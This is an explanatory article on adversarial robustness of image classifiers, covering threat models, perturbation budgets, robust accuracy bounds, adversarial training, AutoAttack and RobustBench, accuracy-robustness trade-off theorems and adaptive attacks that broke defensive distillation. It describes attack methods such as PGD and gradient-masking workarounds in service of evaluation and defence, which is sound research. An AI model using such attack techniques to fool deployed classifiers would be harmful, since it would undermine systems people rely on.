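# What counts as solving adversarial robustness

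## Adversarial examples and the parts of a robustness claim

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to give correct outputs even when someone has designed its inputs to make it fail. The problem is older than modern neural networks. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces it to 2004, when researchers altered spam e-mails until simple spam filters let them through. Research on the problem grew into a large field after 2013, when researchers showed that they could change an image classifier's answer with alterations people could hardly see.

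Researchers have proposed many defences since then. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write that other researchers quickly show most of these defences to be less robust than claimed. Much of the problem is that defences are hard to test well. But "robust" also has several meanings, and a model can be robust in one sense and very fragile in another.

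### The ostrich experiment

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. One of their experiments used AlexNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories. They took photographs that AlexNet labelled correctly and looked for the smallest change to each that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph they displayed "ostrich", although each looked the same as the original to a person.

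Given an image *x* (a list of pixel values between 0 and 1), a classifier *f* and a wrong label *l*, the task is to find the shortest change *r* for which *f(x + r) = l* and every pixel of *x + r* stays between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so Szegedy and colleagues used a standard optimisation method that trades the size of the change against how far the network still is from the wrong label. The average distortion over 64 randomly chosen examples was 0.0065. If they measured it as they did elsewhere in the paper, as the square root of the mean squared change per pixel, that is less than two of the 255 steps between black and white.

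Random changes of this size have almost no effect. Szegedy and colleagues compared random and designed changes on MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. Designed changes with an average distortion of 0.058 reduced one small network's accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, so a test with random noise would not have revealed this network's weakness.

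### Small changes or any designed input

The 2013 paper used "adversarial example" to mean an image with an imperceptible change, and many researchers still use the term in roughly that way. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), also describes samples that are similar to the original, for instance by some measure of distance.

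Goodfellow, who coined the term, has moved away from this definition. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), he prefers one that he and his co-authors had published in OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), where an adversarial example is an input that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". The attacker doesn't have to make only a small change, or even start from an existing image. Goodfellow's own example is a phone picture he took of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". He counts it as adversarial because he deliberately looked for a setting that would fool the model.

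He also concludes that a model's answer should be judged against the truth about the input, which human perception only approximates. People fall for optical illusions, and a machine might one day be harder to fool than they are. His other conclusion is that an input can be an adversarial example even if it fails to fool the model. If only successful ones counted, every model's error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition, and nobody could measure progress.

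The choice between the narrow and broad definitions decides what a solution would have to achieve. A classifier might ignore every invisible change to a picture of a stop sign but read the sign as "yield" once someone puts stickers on it. The stickered sign is an adversarial example only under the broad definition, so under the narrow one the classifier has none left. The EU's AI Act uses the broad wording. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page lists "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" among the attacks that makers of high-risk systems must address where appropriate, and it sets no limit on how far such an input may differ from an ordinary one. Defining an adversarial example broadly, as an input designed to make a model err, is the safer starting point because it includes the narrow definition as a special case.

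### Threat models, distances and budgets

Under the broad definition, nobody can test a defence against "any designed input" without first specifying which inputs count and who designs them. A threat model does this by stating what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute.

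An attacker may want any error (an untargeted attack) or one particular error (a targeted attack). Goodfellow gives the example of an intruder trying to get past a face-recognition lock. The system has to mistake the intruder for someone with access, not just for a random stranger. Similarly, in malware detection, the defender may care only about malicious programs that the detector classifies as harmless.

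What the attacker may change is harder to pin down. For images, researchers mostly let the attacker start from a real test image and move a limited distance from it. The limit is the perturbation budget, written ε, and the two usual ways of measuring distance are these:

- The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. A budget of 0.3 lets the attacker alter every pixel, each by up to 0.3.
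- The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance: square the change to each pixel value, add up the squares and take the root. One large change uses up the budget quickly, while many tiny ones cost little.

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances between two images can differ widely. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. Turning one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 by both measures, but changing all 784 by 0.3 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.3 and an ℓ2 distance of 8.4 (0.3 times the root of 784). Goodfellow gives the example of a handwritten 4 whose nearest neighbour of another class by ℓ2 distance is a 9, at 2.83. With random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, the image is still a 4, but its ℓ2 distance from the original is 4.8. An ℓ2 budget large enough to include the noisy 4 would therefore also include a real 9, and the evaluation would count a model's correct classification of that 9 as an error.

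Testers cannot ask a person to label every altered image, so they assume that any image within a distance ε of a labelled image has the same label. Goodfellow therefore thinks ε should be as large as it can be while that assumption holds. He calls it a common misconception that the changes have to be too small to notice.

Robustness also becomes impossible if the attacker's budget is too large. With a budget above 0.5 per pixel under ℓ∞, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label correctly. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) makes this point about an earlier defence whose inventors had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. That figure cannot be the defence's true accuracy under attack. The inventors had tested it only with a weak attack that did not find the grey square.

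Distance budgets suit images better than most other inputs. An attacker can rewrite as much of a malicious program as he likes, as long as it still does its damage, and someone trying to get a forbidden answer from a chatbot has no fixed budget.

The last part of the threat model is the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal parameters. A black-box attacker does not, though some threat models let him send the model inputs and see the outputs. Most serious evaluations assume white-box access, on the principle, which Carlini and colleagues take from cryptography, that a defender should not count on keeping the method of defence secret. A model that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a less informed attacker with otherwise equal powers, but the converse does not hold. The order of moves also matters. If the attacker has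 to commit first, the defender can train on the attacks and, according to Goodfellow, usually wins. Defence is extremely difficult when the defender commits first and the attacker can respond, and Goodfellow gives this as the main reason the problem was unsolved.

### Robust accuracy and its two bounds

Once the allowed changes are fixed, a single number can describe how well a classifier holds up. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. For *n* test images *xᵢ* with correct labels *yᵢ*, a distance *D* and a budget ε:

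$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{x':\,D(x_i,x')\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x')=y_i\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the model labels the altered image *x′* correctly and 0 if it does not. The minimum is over every altered image within the budget, so a single error gives the test image a score of 0. With ε = 0, the formula gives clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the model labels correctly.

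The minimum is hard to compute because the region around even one small image contains far too many altered versions to check. Carlini and colleagues note that computing it exactly is usually infeasible, so in practice researchers bound it from above and below.

Suppose a team tests a classifier on 100 images, and it labels 95 correctly when the images are unmodified. The best attack the team knows finds an allowed change that produces a wrong answer for 35 of those 95, leaving 60. The team also proves that no allowed change can alter the correct answer for 45 images, by calculating limits on the network's output over all allowed changes at once. The true robust accuracy is then between 45% and 60%.

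Attacks give an upper bound of 60 on the number of images for which the classifier is robust, because a better attack might succeed where these failed. Proofs give a lower bound of 45, because the lack of a proof may only mean that the proof method was too weak. Nobody knows whether the classifier is robust on the remaining 15 images, where the attacks failed but there is no proof. A better attack could lower the upper bound, and a better proof method could raise the lower bound, without any change to the classifier.

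The arithmetic works only if the attack and the proof use the same distance and the same budget. When the team runs several attacks, the right figure is the number of images that withstand all of them, since a real attacker can try every attack on each image. If 70 images withstand one attack and 68 withstand another, but only 60 withstand both, the figure is 60. Carlini and colleagues warn against reporting only the attack with the best average, which here would give 68. The bounds also hold only for these 100 images. How the model would perform on other images is a statistical question that the proofs don't address.

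### Adversarial training

The same formula suggests a way to build a better classifier. Adversarial training means training a model on inputs altered to fool it. Szegedy and colleagues already tried it on MNIST, mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary images, and Mądry and colleagues later wrote it as one problem with an attack nested inside it:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

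Here θ stands for the network's parameters, δ for the change to the image and *S* for the set of allowed changes. *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the correct label. The attacker looks for the allowed change that makes the loss largest (the inner maximum), while the trainer looks for parameters that keep the loss as low as possible even under that change (the outer minimum).

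Training alternates between altering images to raise the network's loss and adjusting the network to reduce it. The attack, called projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random point within the budget around each image. It computes which direction for each pixel would raise the loss, takes a small step that way, moves the image back within the budget if necessary, and repeats. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss on the altered image and goes on to the next. The repetition matters because when Mądry and colleagues trained a network on a single large step, it learned to resist that step but had no resistance to PGD.

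Their results were good on MNIST and middling on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, an ordinarily trained network's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under a one-step attack, while the adversarially trained network kept 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR-10, where the attack could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, the adversarially trained network scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under attack. Its clean accuracy was 7.9 percentage points below the 95.2% reached by an ordinarily trained network of the same design. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) had already observed that no model resisted adversarial changes while keeping state-of-the-art accuracy on clean inputs.

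Mądry and colleagues present the formula as a guarantee that if the inner maximum is small, no allowed change does much harm. Relying on that guarantee requires finding the maximum, and PGD can get stuck on a lower peak. They tested for this by restarting the attack 100,000 times on each of a handful of images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. That is decent evidence, though not proof, that attacks of this general type would not do much better, and they concede that isolated higher peaks could exist. The 45.8% is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, like the 60 surviving images in the example above. In their CIFAR-10 results, accuracy was 56.1% under one step, 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty, so stopping at the one-step attack would have overstated the network's robustness by at least ten points.

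### The four blanks in a claim of success

Anyone who announces that a model is robust has to fill in four blanks, openly or by default. For the CIFAR-10 network they read as follows:

- **The task and its errors.** The network assigns one of ten labels to a photograph, and any wrong label is an error.
- **The allowed inputs.** These are the test photographs with each colour value moved by at most 8 out of 255.
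- **The attacker's knowledge and resources.** The attacker knows the whole network and can run PGD for twenty steps.
- **The pass mark.** There was none. Mądry and colleagues called the resistance significant and "still far from satisfactory".

Changing one part of a robustness claim can change the result substantially. Accuracy was 50.0% when the attacker prepared the seven-step attack on the network itself, 64.2% when the attacker used a separately trained copy and transferred the images, and 86.0%, almost as high as on clean images, when the copy had only ordinary training. All three numbers describe one network under one budget, and someone careless or with a stake in the result could quote any of them. The allowed inputs matter just as much. The MNIST network held up well to ε = 0.3, the budget used in its training, but its accuracy dropped sharply soon beyond that.

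The terms of a robustness claim apply to its critics too. If a defender claims robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, Carlini and colleagues hold that only an attack within that limit refutes the claim. Another kind of successful attack is worth publishing because it may show that the defence has little practical use, but the defender never claimed to stop it. This seems fair, though it lets a defender avoid refutation by claiming very little.

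The pass mark is the part of a robustness claim that people most often leave out, sometimes on purpose. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of robustness, with technical solutions suited to the circumstances and the risks. It sets no number and leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

### Why the reason for testing sets the pass mark

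A law that covers many kinds of system could hardly set a single figure for robustness, because the right figure depends on why people want it. Carlini and colleagues give three common reasons for evaluating robustness.

The most obvious goal is to defend against someone who will attack the system, such as a spammer or a malware writer. The defence succeeds if the errors this attacker can actually cause are rare enough, or unprofitable enough, for the harm to be tolerable. Robust accuracy alone is a poor measure of this because, as Goodfellow points out, an attacker who has found one input that works can send it repeatedly. A model that resists attacks on 99% of test inputs may therefore still fail to stop him. In other cases, a weak model is safe enough because nobody has a motive to attack it. Carlini and colleagues note that few people would profit from altering road signs to crash a self-driving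 car, although this is a popular example in the literature.

The frequency of attacks matters too. Goodfellow compared an undefended classifier with a more robust one that made more mistakes on clean images. If all errors are equally bad, the robust classifier was the better choice only if adversarial examples made up more than about 7.1% of the inputs. That threshold is uncertain because it was calculated from accuracy under one known attack.

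The second reason applies even when nobody is attacking the system. Engineers may want to know the worst that a system could do in a world full of rare accidents, and random tests are bad at revealing this. If a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. A deliberate search can do far better, so engineers can use attacks to measure worst-case behavior. For this purpose, a system passes only if it never fails under any of the conditions it could meet, preferably with a proof. A failure counts even if an attacker would have needed secret knowledge to find it, since nature might produce the same input by chance. The list of allowed inputs deserves the scrutiny, because a perfect score on a list that leaves out fog doesn't show how the system performs in fog.

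The remaining reason Carlini and colleagues give is to measure how far machine learning has come towards human abilities. Models that beat people on ordinary images sometimes do no better than random guessing after changes that would not trouble even the least informed person. The natural pass mark is the human score on the same altered inputs, which may be below 100% because people who see an image only briefly also appear to be fooled by some adversarial examples. A model could reach this mark and still be unsafe to use where a determined attacker could exploit the errors that people also make.

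The classifier from the worked example, with a robust accuracy somewhere between 45% and 60%, fails the worst-case test because the team already has 35 altered images that it misclassifies. Comparing it with people would require showing them the same images. Whether it is good enough to face a real attacker depends on which errors the attacker wants, how much they are worth to him, and whether any of the 35 images would serve his purpose.

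## Solved as low error under a fixed perturbation budget

Leaderboards for adversarial robustness rank image classifiers by their robust accuracy under one distance metric and one perturbation budget. For CIFAR-10, these are usually the ℓ∞ distance and ε = 8/255, which Mądry and colleagues used. Under this standard, the problem is solved once robust accuracy on the test images reaches a chosen threshold. There are at least three candidate thresholds, and they lead to very different conclusions.

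The strictest standard is a robust accuracy of 100%. The unaltered image is one of the allowed inputs, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, and a perfect score would require a classifier that makes no mistakes on unaltered images. Even the best undefended CIFAR-10 model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has a clean accuracy of only 99.50%.

Parity is a weaker demand. It requires only that robust accuracy equal clean accuracy, so that the attacker gains nothing by attacking. This alone is too easy to achieve, because a program that answers "cat" to every picture scores 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, with or without an attack. Parity only makes sense with a minimum clean accuracy, and the natural minimum is what a good undefended model achieves.

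The last standard is tolerance, an error rate low enough for the task. An engineer deciding whether to deploy a classifier would use this standard, but couldn't get that rate from a leaderboard.

### How AutoAttack and RobustBench score a model

Scores are only comparable if everyone faces the same attack. PGD, the step-by-step attack that Mądry and colleagues used, depends heavily on settings such as the step size, and a badly tuned attack makes a defence look good. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore built AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that leaves the tester nothing to tune:

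1. Auto-PGD climbs the ordinary training loss for 100 steps. It starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stalled, it halves the step and resumes from the best image so far.
2. A second version of Auto-PGD uses a different loss and aims at nine wrong labels in turn.
3. The FAB attack looks for the smallest change that produces each of nine wrong labels, and succeeds if one of those changes fits within the budget.
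4. Square Attack ignores the network's internals. It tries random changes, looks at the output scores, and has 5,000 tries per image.

The second attack needs its own loss because the ordinary one can go flat. When a network is almost 100% confident, the slope of the ordinary loss rounds to zero in the computer's arithmetic, and PGD has no direction to follow. A defender can cause this by accident just by multiplying all of the network's output scores by 1,000, which doesn't change a single decision. Croce and Hein's replacement is a ratio:

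$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here *z_y* is the score of the correct label, and *z*₍₁₎ and *z*₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. The ratio is positive only when the network misclassifies the image, and multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change it.

Under AutoAttack, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network had accuracies of 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10% under the individual attacks, and 44.04% under all four combined. The combined figure is three points below the 47.04% that Croce and Hein list as the earlier reported result. AutoAttack gave a lower figure than the original paper for all but one of 49 models without random components, and some defences failed completely.

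Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) turned the test into a public leaderboard, *RobustBench*. They run AutoAttack themselves on each submitted model, and if anyone's attack finds a lower accuracy, the leaderboard shows that figure too. They exclude models that use randomness, models that give attackers no gradient to follow, and models that solve an optimisation problem for every input, because such designs often defeat standard attacks without being much more robust. AutoAttack also prints a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the other attacks have run. Square Attack has no access to the network's internals, so it shouldn't beat attacks that do, and the warning suggests that those attacks have failed. For one model that showed this pattern, 30 restarts of Square Attack lowered robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

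All of these scores are upper bounds. Croce and colleagues did not report proved lower bounds because these are often far below the true value, especially for networks that were not trained to be verifiable.

### The record from 2017 to 2026

Mądry's network is a useful starting point because most later record holders on CIFAR-10 use refined versions of adversarial training. Much of the progress came from larger networks and more training images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the record model in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) on 500 million image samples, about seven in eight of them synthetic. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

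The current leader is that same network with an addition from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024). Whenever an internal signal comes close to its average over the training images, the modified network replaces it with that average, which removes small variations that an attacker could exploit.

| Year | What the model added | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Adversarial training with PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.04% |
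| 2019 | Extra training images | 59.53% |
| 2020 | A much larger network, with extra images | 65.88% |
| 2021 | Better data augmentation | 66.58% |
| 2023 | Synthetic images from better generators | 70.69% |
| 2023 | A modified network design | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Far more synthetic images, a larger network (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 73.71% |
| 2024 | Signals near their average flattened (Amini and colleagues) | 75.28% |

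The best result improved by almost 22 points in the first three years and by 9.4 in the next four. In July 2026, Bunzel found that the leaderboard's newest entry still dated from 2024. Progress may have become very hard, or researchers may have moved on to other problems and stopped submitting models. A better classifier may exist outside the leaderboard.

The last 1.57 points are also slightly more doubtful than the rest. Amini and colleagues note that training signals can't pass through their flattened regions, so they modify the network only after training. Gradient-based attacks depend on the same kind of signal, so part of the gain could come from hampering those attacks. Square Attack offers some protection against this because it uses no gradients, but it is only one of the four attacks.

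Robust accuracy has also risen on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 categories, where the budget is half as large (ε = 4/255). A 2019 model kept 27.6% accuracy when Croce and Hein tested it on 1,000 images. A model in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reached 47.60%. By 2024 the record stood at 59.56%, and Amini and colleagues raised it to 62.12%, with a clean accuracy of 78.80%. On CIFAR-100, which has small pictures like CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, the best model keeps only 44.78% at the 8/255 budget. The CIFAR-10 figure is therefore a poor guide to how well the same methods do on harder tasks.

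### The 2024 record against the three marks

Bartoldson's model classifies 93.68% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack. The attack increases the number of errors on the 10,000 test images about fourfold, from 632 to 2,629. It succeeds on 1,997 (21%) of the 9,368 images that the model classifies correctly when clean.

The defended model fails the test of perfection because it misclassifies 2,629 images under attack. It also fails parity, since its accuracy under attack is 20 points below even its own clean accuracy, which is almost six points below that of the best undefended model.

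That loss occurs across the leaderboard. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with undefended ones and found none that matched the best undefended model for its dataset. Part of the difference comes from robust models using older network designs. Compared with undefended networks of the same or a similar design, the average loss still ranged from 3.5 points on the easiest leaderboard to 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Only two robust models scored higher than their undefended counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. These comparisons are rough because about half of them use a related design, as nobody had published a score for the exact one.

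Tolerance is harder to judge because it depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose that an undefended classifier gets 99.50% of clean images right and none of the attacked ones, and that attackers supply a share *q* of all inputs. The two error rates, in per cent, are then:

$$\text{undefended: } 0.5(1-q)+100q \qquad\quad \text{robust: } 6.32(1-q)+26.29q$$

The defended and undefended models have equal error rates when the share of inputs supplied by attackers, *q*, is about 7.3%. Below that, the record-breaking defence causes more errors than it prevents. Goodfellow calculated a similar threshold, 7.1%, for another pair of classifiers in 2018. For the ImageNet leader, compared with the best undefended model (91.0% accuracy), the threshold is about 16%.

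The risk is greater if, as Goodfellow warned, the attacker can keep resending an input that has worked, because the 79% of attacks that fail then hardly slow him down. The average also hides differences between classes. Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy varied widely from class to class in the models they compared, and was especially low for "deer" under ℓ∞ attacks. It is hard to think of a security task that could tolerate these figures. A task with few attackers, where mistakes do little harm, might tolerate them, but an undefended model would probably serve it better.

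### MNIST as the nearest thing to a solved case

MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, is much closer to being solved by this standard. Its budget is ε = 0.3, almost ten times larger than on CIFAR-10, because the images are nearly black and white and a digit stays readable under large changes in grey. Mądry's network has 88.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best model in Croce and Hein's 2020 comparison has 93.96%, and its developers had proved that it classifies at least 93.32% of the test images correctly under any allowed change. Its true robust accuracy therefore lies between those two figures, which differ by 64 of the 10,000 test images.

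The measurement is close to settled, although the score still fails two of the marks. The model misclassifies 1.62% of clean digits and at least 6.04% of digits under attack. The error rate therefore rises by a factor of at least 3.7, which is nearly as bad as on CIFAR-10. Whether a 6% error rate is tolerable depends on the use. If errors on separate digits are independent, a system that reads five-digit postcodes would get the whole code right 92% of the time on clean digits and at most 73% of the time under attack.

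The MNIST result also depends on the choice of distance. In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (2018), Schott and colleagues attacked Mądry's network under ℓ2 and ℓ0, which counts how many pixels the attacker changes, regardless of how much each one changes. The network was highly vulnerable to both attacks. They concluded that it had overfitted to ℓ∞, and that even under ℓ∞ it did little better than simply rounding every pixel to black or white before classifying the image.

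Rounding works well against an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 because an attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to at most 0.3, and rounding returns it to 0. Most of an MNIST image is pure black or white, so rounding removes nearly all of the perturbation. Under ℓ2, the attacker can concentrate the perturbation on the pixels that matter. Since ℓ2 adds squares, a budget of 1.5 is enough to raise nine black pixels to the halfway point of 0.5 (0.5² × 9 = 1.5²). Rounding can turn these into white dots, which can change a digit a lot if they are well placed. A defence that has learned something like rounding would pass the ℓ∞ test and fail the ℓ2 test, and a person would see no reason for the difference.

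A ranking of defences at a single perturbation budget ε may not show which defence is better in general. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, ran 15 attacks on 16 models over a range of budgets and found that one defence could beat another at one budget and lose to it at a different one. They recommend plotting accuracy over the whole range. Croce and colleagues accept a version of this criticism. They describe robustness to small ℓ∞ or ℓ2 changes as necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good leaderboard score doesn't make a model safe to deploy.

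### Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict

The scores may be low because researchers haven't found the right method yet. Several theorems seem to support a more pessimistic view, that perfection and parity are impossible.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that training for robustness can reduce accuracy even with unlimited data. In their artificial two-class task, one strong feature indicates the correct class 95% of the time, and an attacker with a small budget can't reverse it. There are also thousands of weak features, each very noisy and tilted only slightly toward the correct class. Averaged together, the weak features are right more than 99% of the time, but an attacker can shift each one by twice its tilt, so that they all favor the wrong class.

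A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% with or without an attack. To do better on clean data, it has to follow the weak features in the 5% of cases where the strong one is wrong. The attack makes the other 95% of cases look exactly like these exceptions, so the classifier follows the weak features there too, and they are now wrong. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy misclassifies 1% of all cases, which is at most a fifth of the exceptions. It can therefore be right on at most a fifth of the attacked cases that look like them, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

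The mathematics is sound, but it is unclear whether photographs resemble this task. Accuracy and robustness conflict only if many individually fragile features improve accuracy and the sturdy features are insufficient on their own. People classify these photographs very accurately and aren't fooled by most small changes, which suggests that sturdy features are enough for people.

### The impossibility theorems

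Another family of results relies on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. One example uses points with thousands of coordinates, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If a classifier errs on 1% of these points, at least half of all points lie within an ℓ2 distance of 2.33 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 4.65, wherever the errors are. These distances are small: with 3,072 coordinates, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, two random points are typically 78 apart. Reducing the error rate to 0.01% hardly helps, because at least half of all points still lie within 3.72 of an error.

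Each theorem needs a premise that makes images behave somewhat like these points:

- Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, in *Adversarial Vulnerability for Any Classifier* (2018), assume that a smooth process generates images from bell-curve noise, so that a small change in the noise makes only a small change in the image.
- Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (2018), assume that the images of a class are not packed too densely into a small part of the space of all possible images. The tighter the packing, the weaker their bound.
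- Dohmatob, in *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2019), assumes that each class is concentrated in roughly the way that a bell curve is, and that the classifier makes at least some errors on it. Robust accuracy then falls quickly towards zero once the budget passes a threshold.

Real photographs may not satisfy these premises. Almost every random grid of pixels looks like static, so photographs probably occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. If so, Shafahi's bound may be too weak to rule anything out. Shafahi and colleagues call the question in their title ill-posed because the answer depends on the dataset, the attacker's strength and the distance metric.

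The error rate under attack depends heavily on how distance is measured. Suppose the classifier in the bell-curve example makes all its errors where the first coordinate is below −2.33. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 2.33 can cause an error on half of all points by shifting only that coordinate. An attacker who may shift each coordinate by at most 0.1 raises the error rate only from 1% to 1.3%. A theorem about ℓ2 may therefore guarantee very little under ℓ∞ at 8/255. The proved 93.32% on MNIST also shows that high robust accuracy is possible at a generous budget on at least one real image dataset.

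### Replies to the pessimists

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, blame the apparent conflict on the usual definition of an error. When a real 9 lies within the budget of a real 4, as in Goodfellow's example, robust accuracy penalises a classifier for labelling both correctly. They propose to count a change as adversarial only if a reference classifier *g*, such as a person, gives the same answer before and after it. For a classifier *f*, the adversarial risk is then:

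$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\substack{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\\ g(x+\delta)=g(x)}} \mathbf{1}[f(x+\delta)\neq g(x)]-\mathbf{1}[f(x)\neq g(x)]\right]$$

The condition under the maximum is new. The subtraction removes images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack, since those are ordinary errors.

Their first theorem assumes that the reference always gives the most probable label, which makes it as accurate as any classifier can be. Any classifier that minimises a weighted sum of ordinary and adversarial risk is then also as accurate as possible, whatever the weight, so accuracy and robustness no longer conflict. A second theorem reaches the same conclusion without the new condition if the most probable label never changes within ε of any image that actually occurs.

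The new definition fully resolves the example of the 4 and the 9, but only partly resolves Tsipras's. In his task, the attack reverses thousands of weak features, which makes the other class the most probable label. An ideal statistical reference would also switch to that class, so the attack no longer counts under the new definition. A person who looked only at the strong feature would not change their answer, but would be right only 95% of the time. Suggala and colleagues accept that the conflict can return when the reference is less accurate than the best possible classifier. The disagreement is over who should judge the altered image. Most people would choose a human judge for photographs, but nobody has shown that human answers are always the most probable ones.

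*A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) keeps the usual definition and checks whether the data allow a classifier to meet it. In several standard image collections, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, images of different classes were more than twice the usual budget ε apart under ℓ∞, except for a few duplicates and mislabelled images. When classes are that far apart, a classifier with perfect clean and robust accuracy exists. An image that an attacker has moved by at most ε is still more than ε from every image of another class, so a classifier that gives it the label of the nearest original is always right.

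However, that rule requires access to every image it might have to classify. With only a training set, labelling new photographs by the nearest training image in pixel distance works badly. The result shows that the data don't make a trade-off unavoidable, so Yang and colleagues blame existing training methods, which produce networks whose answers change too abruptly or generalise poorly. The result doesn't show that anyone can learn the ideal classifier from a realistic number of examples.

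Distances between real photographs don't show whether an altered photograph still looks like its original class. An altered photograph of a cat can be far from every real photograph of a dog in the collection and still look like a dog. Bartoldson and colleagues, who predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, found in a small human study that some of AutoAttack's images no longer matched their labels. If that is right, even an ideal classifier can't score 100% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, because the test marks some correct answers as errors.

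## Solved as surviving attacks designed against the defence

Every robust accuracy on a leaderboard is an upper bound, so it is only as trustworthy as the attacks used to measure it. Researchers therefore care a lot about whether a defence has survived attempts to break it. A defence is unbroken if nobody has shown that it performs worse than its inventors claimed under the threat model they stated.

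A defence can stay unbroken for a long time and still be a bad one, so surviving attacks is not enough to call robustness solved. Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% accuracy under attack for their CIFAR-10 network in 2017, and AutoAttack later lowered that only to 44.04%. The claim held up well, but the network still gets more than half of the attacked images wrong.

A defence can also go from unbroken to broken without changing, because one better attack is enough to lower its measured accuracy. If new attacks don't lower it, the measured accuracy may be the true value, or nobody may have thought of the right attack yet. Surviving attacks is therefore better treated as evidence that a model meets some other standard, such as low error, than as a standard in itself.

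### Why old attacks say little

How much evidence survival provides depends on who attacked the defence and how. Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation that uses only existing attacks very limited, even if those attacks are the best available. Researchers developed and tuned them against earlier defences, so there is a good chance they will work badly against a new one. The defender also usually has these attacks while building the defence and keeps whatever changes stop them, so a low attack success rate at the end partly reflects that selection.

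An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence. The attacker works out why known attacks fail against that defence, then designs a new attack or changes an old one to get around the obstacle. Often the defence has only made the inputs that fool the model harder to find, without removing them.

"Adaptive" has two meanings, as He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE*. Security researchers use it for an attacker who refines an attack by trying it repeatedly on the target, while machine-learning researchers use it for one who knows how the defence works. A program that rewrites its attack 250 times may have been built without any knowledge of the defence. Passing one kind of test doesn't imply passing the other, so it is worth checking which kind a developer means by "adaptive".

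### Obfuscated gradients and the defences that relied on them

Defensive distillation was the first famous defence to fail in this way. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed it in 2015, in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a second network on the output probabilities of the first, with a setting that made the second extremely confident in normal use. On one network, the defence cut an attack's success rate from 95% to below 0.5%.

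In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017), Carlini and Wagner then designed stronger attacks that succeeded 100% of the time on both distilled and ordinary networks. The older attacks had failed because they relied on gradients, which are almost zero when a network is overconfident. Croce and Hein later addressed this problem with a new loss in AutoAttack.

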